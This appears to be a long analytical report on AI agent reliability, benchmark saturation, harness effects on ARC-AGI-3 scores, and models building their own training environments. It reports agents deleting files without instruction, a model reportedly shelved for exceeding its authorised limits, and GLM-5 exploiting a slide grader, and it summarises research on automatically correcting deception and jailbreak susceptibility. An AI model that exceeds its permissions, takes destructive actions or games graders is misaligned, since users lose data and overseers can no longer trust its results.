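METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger collection as nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were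 still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding.

### From test tasks to office requests

Most of METR's tasks before November were self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program could mark right or wrong. METR says agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

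Naam tries to measure this difference using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. He concludes that models succeed 80% of the time on requests that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some requests were ambiguous or impossible. Forecasts based on general capability scores and METR's trend would have been roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

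The comparison exaggerates the difference. The longer figures are forecasts, not measurements of the same models on METR's tasks. METR's human testers are also new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that they may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project well. Even if we allow for the full factor of ten, the forecasts are still three or four times too long. Vague instructions and missing background could easily explain the remaining difference.

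Published success rates can also include human help. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The assisted tasks show that agents and people can complete long tasks together, but they are misleading evidence of what an agent can finish alone.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

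Some work needs far more than 99% reliability. Suppose a bank wants to be 95% confident that an agent sends fewer than one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. It can test the agent on a series of payments and hope to see no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, so the bank needs enough runs to bring this below 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

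It therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 in total to reach the same conclusion. If engineers fix the fault by retraining the model, the earlier runs tested a different model, so strictly speaking the count should start again.

Even a much better agent could fail this test. An agent that averages one mistake per 10,000 payments has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 payments.

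Checking the runs is also expensive. At half an hour each, 3,000 runs would take an expert 1,500 hours, or about $127,500 at the $85 an hour that Mercor's contractors earn on average. A model could check them instead, but it would also make mistakes. The grader for the original APEX-Agents was good, but it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that answers had met. At that rate, it would report about 57 failures in 3,000 perfect runs with one criterion each, and somebody would have to check them all. It also passed 1.3% of the criteria that answers hadn't met, so it could miss the rare failure that the test was meant to find.

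Rare failures are also hard to train away, because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose scores differ. If a model fails one attempt in ten, 81% of groups of 16 attempts will include a failure. If it fails one in 1,000, only 1.6% will, and nearly all the computing goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing. Developers who can find situations in which the model fails more often can train it on those instead.

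In APEX-Agents, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, or about one in 850, although no task included an instruction to do so. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking deleted nothing in 3,840 runs each. The calculation used for the bank would give 95% confidence that each of these three models had a true rate below about one in 1,280.

Even this is too generous, because the 3,840 runs were eight attempts at each of 480 tasks, and we learn less from eight attempts at one task than from attempts at eight different ones. We would also learn little about situations outside the 480 tasks, however many runs we added. A developer can show, at considerable cost, that failures are rare within a bounded task set, but it can't do the same for the long tail of other situations because it can't list what to test.

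### Checking the work

People aren't 99.9% reliable either. Mercor's experts put the original APEX-Agents tasks through several rounds of review, yet when other experts attempted 96 of them, about one in ten had a minor problem in its wording, rubric or other details. The experts averaged nearly 13 years' experience. Firms get dependable work from fallible people by having someone else check it, and they can do the same with models.

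A reviewer who catches 90% of failures would reduce a 16% failure rate to 1.6%. A second, equally good reviewer would reduce it to 0.16%, but only if the two tended to miss different things. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same things, and a copy of GPT-5.2 might well mistake the same ten orders for November's full list.

Whether an agent saves time depends on how quickly a person can check its work. Suppose an expert needs 82 minutes for a task, as in Mercor's trial, and 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt. Suppose also that she finds every failure and does those tasks herself.

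| Agent's success rate | Expert's average time per task |
|---|---|
| No agent | 82 minutes |
| 24% | 77 minutes |
| 84% | 28 minutes |

An agent at January's level would have saved almost none of the expert's time, while one at November's level would save about two-thirds of it despite being far from reliable. A higher average is useful even without reliability if checking is quick, but often it isn't. To confirm a price-to-earnings ratio, the expert has to find the same two numbers the agent did, which is nearly the whole task.

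Firms that use agents seem to have settled for short stretches of work between human checks. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners that Mehta and colleagues cite, 68% of deployed agents took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened, and reliability was the main difficulty in developing them. Short stretches make sense under the simple formula, because an agent that is 99% reliable per step completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, and the person can correct a mistake before the next ten steps build on it. But the survey predates most of the models discussed here, and firms may allow longer stretches now.

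### Staying within limits

A firm can also limit what an agent can do. An agent that answers customers' questions might have permission to read orders but not change them, or to issue refunds of up to $50 and ask a manager about anything larger. This caps the loss from each mistake, though it doesn't make mistakes less frequent. If the worst possible mistake is a wrong refund of $50, the firm may not need 3,000 clean runs before it starts using the agent.

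Every limit also makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't delete files can't tidy a folder, and one that has to ask about every payment saves the manager little time. To make the agent more useful, the firm has to trust it to respect limits that the software doesn't enforce.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Narayanan and other researchers at Princeton, divides reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, safety, and predictability, which includes whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. The researchers tested a range of models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

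An agent that exceeds its permissions to complete a task is unreliable even if the result is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Checking the finished work may not catch this kind of failure. A banker who receives a correct valuation has no reason to look for a file that the agent deleted from another folder. She would need a record of everything the agent changed to discover the deletion, or software that blocked the agent from deleting the file.

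## How models do on tasks nobody prepared them for

Developers can measure reliability only on tasks they can list. Sceptics expect models to do badly on other tasks, while their opponents expect a model with enough varied training to handle them. Testing this requires tasks that are new to the model, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks are new because the leading developers don't publish their training data.

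Training can inflate a model's test score in two ways. One is contamination, where the test questions are in the training data and the model may remember the answers. The other is benchmark-directed training, where the developer has the model practise on tasks made to resemble the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare the second to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The pupil gets better at SAT questions, but the score becomes a worse guide to anything else.

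Keeping a test secret prevents contamination, but a developer that knows what sort of task to expect can still build thousands of similar tasks and train on them.

### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of this kind come from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the successors to the ARC puzzles François Chollet created in 2019. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle, and leading scores are measured only on puzzles the foundation doesn't publish. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

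ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal. It has to try moves, see what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

To get full marks, a model has to finish each level in about as few actions as a good human player:

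$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. At launch, the person used for comparison was the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people wouldn't get 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

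The leading models went from almost nothing to full marks in eight months:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's own context management |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

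The best score in March was originally 0.37%, for a Gemini model, but an April revision of the foundation's paper put Opus first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November. These scores could come from general learning, from practice at similar games or from the harness.

### Memory between moves

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at the games and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but losing the reasoning behind them probably made it play worse. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part.

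OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings like these, which every customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

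ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported both kinds of result. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% there, depending on its reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, which retains the model's reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none".

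Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between their scores in the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7% and Sol got 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

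So the harness explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, but it can't explain how Astra worked out the games, because it supplies memory and no knowledge of the rules. Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%.

Models can score highly when the harness does contain such knowledge. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the "Human Intelligence Harness" scored 95.3% on the public games in April. The foundation's staff had put as much of their own understanding into it as they could. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness that drew on people's solution to the game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

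### Practice at similar games

Opus 5 was the first model suspected of being trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private collection of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

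In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. He said a conventional game may not test novelty, and one bad result on an odd game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing badly overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both men were now describing a model that had become better at unfamiliar games in general and much better at the best-known test of them. A mixture of general learning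 and directed practice would produce that pattern.

Nobody has published a similar check on Astra. Its replays show that it was working the games out as it played. It wrote terse notes, almost like algebra, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would also learn to take good notes. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 levels of a simple game could play new levels of it, and small puzzle games may be similar enough that practice on some would help a model play others.

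The other models' scores in ARC Prize's table suggest that doing well on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles isn't enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are meant to measure how well a model handles new tasks, so a single general ability should have produced closer results. Anthropic may have trained its model more on interactive tasks, and some of the difference may come from harnesses, which the table doesn't specify.

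ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games' narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Earlier in the year, when the leading models were still failing, ARC Prize made a broader claim about the games. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as testing the same demands that real tasks make of agents, such as novelty, ambiguity and planning. If that description were complete, a model that mastered the games should also be good at unfamiliar paid work.

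### Problems with no known answer

Unsolved mathematics problems can test a model even when its training data is secret, because it can't memorise an answer that nobody has found. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems named after Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of such problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the test's fixed budget.

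Two out of 68 is about 3%, which would be a dreadful score on an ordinary exam. But no person had solved any of these problems, and nobody knows how many of the other 66 are within reach of anyone. A low score here is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at new problems, while even one real solution is good evidence that it can do something other than remember. (An answer could still have been sitting unnoticed in an old paper.)

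The two solutions are weaker evidence of how models do on unfamiliar kinds of work. Developers have trained models on mathematics for years and can check a proof far more easily than a business plan. An open problem is a new task under old rules, by the definition in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, because the rules of proof are the same for a school exercise and a question that has been open for fifty years.

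### Paid work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, but that AI's wider economic effects remained small. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

GPT-5.2's result was very different on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, from product design and architecture to video animation. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. An agent does each project from beginning to end, and it succeeds only if people judge the result to be as good as a client could expect from a paid professional. GPT-5.2 succeeded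 on six projects, or 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

That was also the record when the index came out in October 2025. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, partly because of a better harness. On 10 November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or 99 of 240 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 51.

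The Center for AI Safety says the record score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate is about right so far, but if it continued, the score would pass 100% by March 2027, so growth has to slow. Welingelichte Kringen adds that the index leaves out talking to clients and jobs that run for months. A model could therefore complete all 240 projects without showing that it can do all remote work.

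The index also shows how little a score on ARC-AGI-3 reveals about paid work:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 41.3% |

From GPT-5.5 to Astra, OpenAI's score on the games rose about 250-fold, partly because of the harness, while its score on freelance projects roughly tripled. Models with almost the same score on the games range from 17% to 41% on the projects. Being able to learn the rules of a small game clearly isn't enough for freelance work, though it may well be necessary.

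### Research and office work at Epoch

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his job, but they failed at all three.

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real simulation, and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data Ho gave it. He sent it about 40 comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems and introduced others. In the end he would rather have started again.
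- Two agents tried to copy a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software. One couldn't manage to copy and paste the text. The other copied the main text and then made up the footnotes.

The copying is tedious, takes Ho about two hours and needs no expertise. He estimated a 10% chance that an agent would manage it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. He finds the article easier than building the website, but he gave an agent a 5% chance of managing the article by the end of 2026.

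Epoch then ran a larger test of the idea, giving six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that models could "not yet" automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues describe this as meeting about two-thirds of the rubric's requirements, which isn't the same as finishing two-thirds of the tasks. For example, an editor still has to fix an article that meets two-thirds of her criteria.

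In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more ambitious task. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Still, the engineering that the agents completed is the part of the work for which developers have prepared their models most.

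### Grading, preparation or something else

The results only partly fit the simple explanation that models are good at whatever a program can grade. The games and the mathematics fit it, and so do the research papers, where the agents could do the engineering but couldn't satisfy the authors. The freelance projects fit it badly. According to Scale AI, agents there do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and organising data, most of which a program can't mark. Programming jobs often fail, although programs are among the easiest things to test. This may be partly because clients judge the whole product and not only whether it passes its tests. The explanation also fits badly with the results on copying footnotes, which is very easy to check.

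The games are a problem for this explanation because they were just as easy to grade in March, when every model scored below 1%, as in September. An automatic grader lets a developer train a model cheaply, but the developer still has to train it.

That suggests preparation as the real cause, as Tom Reed would expect. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 took off after the format became public, and Opus 5 improved more there than on a private test that its developer couldn't have aimed at. Several other results fit badly:

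- Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it never explicitly trained for. Its score on RoboDojo, a simulated robot with two arms, was 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.
- Ethan Mollick, a business professor, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he reports that the model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games that worked first time.
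- GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game that came out after its training data ended, as OpenAI points out.

None of these cases is decisive. The robot claim comes from the company selling the model, Mollick's test is a single demonstration, and Slay the Spire 2 has a well-known predecessor. Programming is a bigger problem for the idea that preparation explains success, since developers have prepared models for it more than for almost anything else, and agents still fail many freelance programming jobs. That idea is also hard to test, because as long as training data stays secret, someone can attribute any success to preparation that nobody outside has seen.

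Preparation and ease of grading are also hard to separate, because developers tend to prepare models for work that they can grade and that pays well. Ho expects slow progress in writing for both reasons. Writing is hard to measure, and it pays less in total than programming. By his figures, America has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000 and some 350,000 people in writing jobs who earn about half as much each, so total wages are roughly nine times as high in programming.

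A better predictor than either may be how much of the information a task requires is given to the model, and how many parts of the result have to agree with each other. An ARC game is self-contained and has a handful of rules. Epoch AI similarly considers GDPval's tasks too clean and self-contained to represent ordinary work. Freelance projects are self-contained too, but the hardest ones for agents involve many files that have to match, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. This would explain how GPT-5.2 could equal experts on GDPval but complete only six of the 240 freelance projects.

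How self-contained a task is doesn't fully explain whether models succeed at it. Moving an article from one program to another is about as self-contained as work gets, but agents failed at it in February. Few projects have more parts that must fit together than an operating system, yet Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 wrote a basic one that runs on a laptop, starting from an empty folder and coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days.

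Mollick also told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick was impressed, but he calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. When the model finished, no grader could have known whether anyone would pay for the newsletter.

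## Whether models can take over the teaching

Practice environments consist mostly of code, and rubrics are text. A model that can program six working games and plan a newsletter could plausibly produce both. If models produced them well enough, people would lose the work of teaching models soon after losing the tasks they taught.

Models could take over the teaching in two ways. Before release, they could make training material, called synthetic data, for themselves or their successors. After release, they could learn from the work they do for each customer, so nobody would have to prepare lessons in advance.

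### How agents build a booking service

The 85 environments of the EnvFactory project came from a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that runs without people. Xu and colleagues gave the steps to several agents. For a hotel-booking service, the sequence would go roughly like this:

1. A search agent compares the existing environments, notices that none covers hotels, and reads the online documentation of real booking services. It then describes the new environment and its tools.
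2. A coding agent designs a database of hotels, rooms and customers, and writes a program for each tool.
3. A testing agent checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without errors, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If something fails, it sends a report to the coding agent, which tries again.
4. The pipeline works out which tools depend on others. Booking a room requires the hotel's ID number, which a customer wouldn't know, so the model must list the hotels first.
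5. A language model turns a chain of such tools into a customer's request. It then makes the request vaguer, because real customers rarely spell out every step.
6. Agents attempt the request several times, and the pipeline keeps the attempt that resolves it best as the reference solution.

The RL grader can't simply compare a new attempt with the reference solution, because an agent that looks up two hotels in the opposite order is equally right. Checking only the final state of the database isn't enough either, since a request for information may leave the database unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the two:

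$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

R_traj measures how closely the tool calls match the reference, R_state measures whether the database ends up in the correct state, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long attempts. α and γ set the weight of each part. Training worked best when the first two had equal weight (α = 0.5), and worse when either was missing.

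### Problems that are neither trivial nor impossible

A working environment is still useless for training if the model always or never completes its task, because GRPO then provides no training signal. A pipeline therefore also has to discard tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the difficulty of programming problems while a model was writing them. A teacher model received 25 to 50 lines of somebody's code as inspiration and wrote a problem, which a student model attempted 32 times. The teacher then received the student's success rate and some of its solutions, and wrote a new version. The new version had to be harder if the student had succeeded more than 65% of the time, and easier if it had never succeeded.

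In one case, the teacher asked how many combinations of dice add up to a given total, and the student succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the student's success rate fell to 25%. Six rounds of such revision produced about four times as many usable problems as writing six problems separately.

The researchers kept problems with success rates between 1% and 97%. Even near those limits, a model can sometimes learn from a problem, because some groups of attempts contain both right and wrong answers. With 16 attempts per group, this happens in 39% of groups at a 97% success rate and in 15% at a 1% success rate.

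The lower limit also removes broken problems, such as one whose description contradicts its hidden tests. But it removes sound problems that are too hard for the student as well, because they also have a success rate of zero. Unless a person or a better model reviews the rejected problems, some of those that would challenge the student most are lost.

### 20,000 synthetic problems against 25,000 real ones

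Sancaktar and colleagues used four environments, each with its own kind of exercise:

- Write a program that turns the given inputs into the right outputs.
- Find an input that makes a given program produce a given output.
- Predict what a given program will produce from a given input.
- Find an input for which a program fails a test.

In all four, the computer checks the answer by running code. The teacher model can write a confusing description, but it can't get its program's output wrong, because the computer produces that output.

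The researchers trained one copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 synthetic problems divided among the four environments, and another on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The copy trained on synthetic problems did better on two mathematics tests, though neither copy had trained for them. It also had a higher pass@10 on new coding problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

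Training Qwen on 81,000 real contest problems instead of 25,000 didn't help much, and its progress still levelled off early. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000 gave better results on most of the coding measures than using the 81,000 real ones.

Variety seems to explain a good deal of this. When all 20,000 synthetic problems came from the first environment, Qwen did worse at mathematics than when they came from four, but its pass@1 on coding was slightly higher. On coding, the extra variety increased the range of problems Qwen could sometimes solve but didn't make a single attempt more reliable, so a firm that uses the first answer would have gained nothing from it.

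The study is good evidence that people don't need to write the individual problems when a computer can check the answers. It provides much less evidence about slide decks or legal advice, because the mathematics and coding tests have definite answers.

### Learning from a stronger model

The teacher in the coding study was GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Most of the models it helped train had 8 billion. GPT-OSS wrote only the problems, and the smaller models learned from their own attempts. In distillation, by contrast, a model imitates a stronger model's answers or recorded work. Surge's office model learned partly this way from Kimi K2.6, and so did the command-line model that Zou and colleagues trained.

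Distillation saves whoever trains the smaller model a great deal of human work, but what that model learns may still have come from people. If a thousand doctors wrote rubrics for the stronger model, the smaller one benefits indirectly, without any more work from the doctors. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, so distillation can't explain how that model came to outperform the others.

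A developer could try to train the teacher and the student together, so that the teacher learns to set more useful problems. Sancaktar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and others in which training the teacher added little to training the student alone. They say the gains from joint training soon level off because the teacher is limited. Their own pipeline used the same model as teacher and student, but gave the teacher more time to think.

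### Agents that choose the training data

An agent can also do the work of an engineer who decides what to train a model on. In PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues introduced in 2026, an agent receives an untuned model, limited computing and one benchmark, and trains the model to do well on that benchmark. PostTrainBench is limited as evidence because it has no separate test of generalisation. The slide experiment at Peking University and Alibaba showed that a model can improve on the benchmark its training imitates while getting worse on another.

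*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the agent has to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. The agent selects up to 40,000 examples from Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, and chooses some of the training settings. A fixed program then fine-tunes the model. The agent sees the model's answers on five practice tests and tries again, for five rounds. At the end, the researchers evaluate the model on five other tests that the agent never saw.

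They tried three agents on three small models. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, did best. In the round with the highest practice scores, it raised scores on unseen tests by an average of 2.3 points. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a small DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3.

The models that came out of the last round were worse. These are the changes that Claude Code had made by then, in points on the unseen tests:

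| Model | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 | −0.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

Two of the three models ended up slightly worse on average than before the agent started. The third, Ministral, accounts for about three-quarters of the best agent's 2.3-point gain, and some of its improvement in medicine came from learning to end an answer with the letter of an option. The final model was worse at mathematics in all nine combinations of agent and model, and in one of them, CheetahClaw with Olmo, it lost at least 16 points.

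These losses are more worrying because the unseen tests were not very different from the practice ones. In every subject except programming, the unseen questions came from the same benchmark as the practice questions.

Unlike a good teacher, each agent also seems to have chosen data based more on its usual picks than on what the model lacked. Each tended to pick certain datasets, and two runs of the same agent shared no more datasets when training the same model than when training different ones. The agents also tried fewer new datasets as the rounds went on.

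But the experiment may underestimate what agents can do. The agents could train only with SFT, which is more likely than RL to damage other skills, and the harness made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues ran one DeepSeek model in all three harnesses, it raised Qwen3-4B's unseen scores by 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. Wang and colleagues ran each only once, but 4.3 points is more than twice what Opus 5 had achieved with Qwen3-4B.

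### Ten faults that already had tests

Anthropic obtained much better results on a different kind of problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten faults in a model's behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to reduce each fault while preserving the model's general ability.

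They found improvements for all ten. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than ParetoRSI-Gym provides. Perhaps it helped that the agents could change the training method and dealt with one fault at a time.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison covers only one of the ten faults, and it may not be fair. The agents reached their figure through repeated testing, while Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the human side as "ideas from experienced researchers". If those ideas went through fewer rounds of testing and revision, the difference partly reflects how many attempts each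 side had.

Chen and colleagues also found, independently of that comparison, that the agents did no better when given human ideas to start from. They suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be right for these faults, but people had already identified them and built public benchmarks to measure them, so the agents had a measure of improvement from the start.

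### Who checks the answer key

When a teacher model writes the reference solutions, RL rewards the student model for repeating the teacher's mistakes. If the solutions are wrong on 10% of tasks, a student that does every task correctly scores 90%, while one that matches every reference solution, including the wrong ones, scores 100%. Random mistakes do limited harm because they have no pattern to learn. But if the teacher always misreads a certain kind of request, the student can learn to misread it in the same way.

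EnvFactory is vulnerable to this problem because a model picks the reference solution from attempts by other agents. Its testing agent and coding agent could also make the same mistake. If the code charges hotel guests for the day of departure and the tests expect that charge, the tests will pass even though every bill is wrong.

Models in training can also exploit unintended faults in their environments, as GLM-5 did with its slide grader. Z.ai's engineers caught it, but they were watching one environment. A pipeline that builds thousands of environments needs some automatic way to find such exploits, and a model used to look for them may miss those it would never generate itself.

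Li and colleagues found in their survey of environments that methods for checking correctness are well established, while methods for checking diversity, complexity and fidelity (how closely an environment resembles the real thing) are much less studied. It is therefore easier for a pipeline to confirm that a booking tool runs than to confirm that real hotels take bookings that way.

Some judgements have no automatic check. A program can measure the white space on a slide but can't determine whether a consultant would be proud to present it. A pipeline also can't work out from public documents that one client dislikes pie charts, so somebody has to supply that fact.

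People contributed to all four projects, but rarely to individual tasks:

| Project | What models did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Proposed, built and tested environments, and wrote requests and solutions | Documentation of real services, the kinds of check, the reward formula |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Wrote problems and adjusted their difficulty | Four kinds of exercise, limits on success rates, much of the code used as inspiration |
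| Wang and colleagues | Chose datasets and some training settings | Five subjects with their tests, the training method, some of the datasets |
| Chen and colleagues | Proposed training methods and data | Ten faults and the benchmarks that measure them |

In each case people decided what counted as success. That takes expertise but not necessarily many hours, since four kinds of exercise were enough to generate 20,000 problems. People save less time when success is hard to define. For example, a lawyer who writes a rubric for one contract can't be sure it suits the next.

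### Learning from yesterday's work

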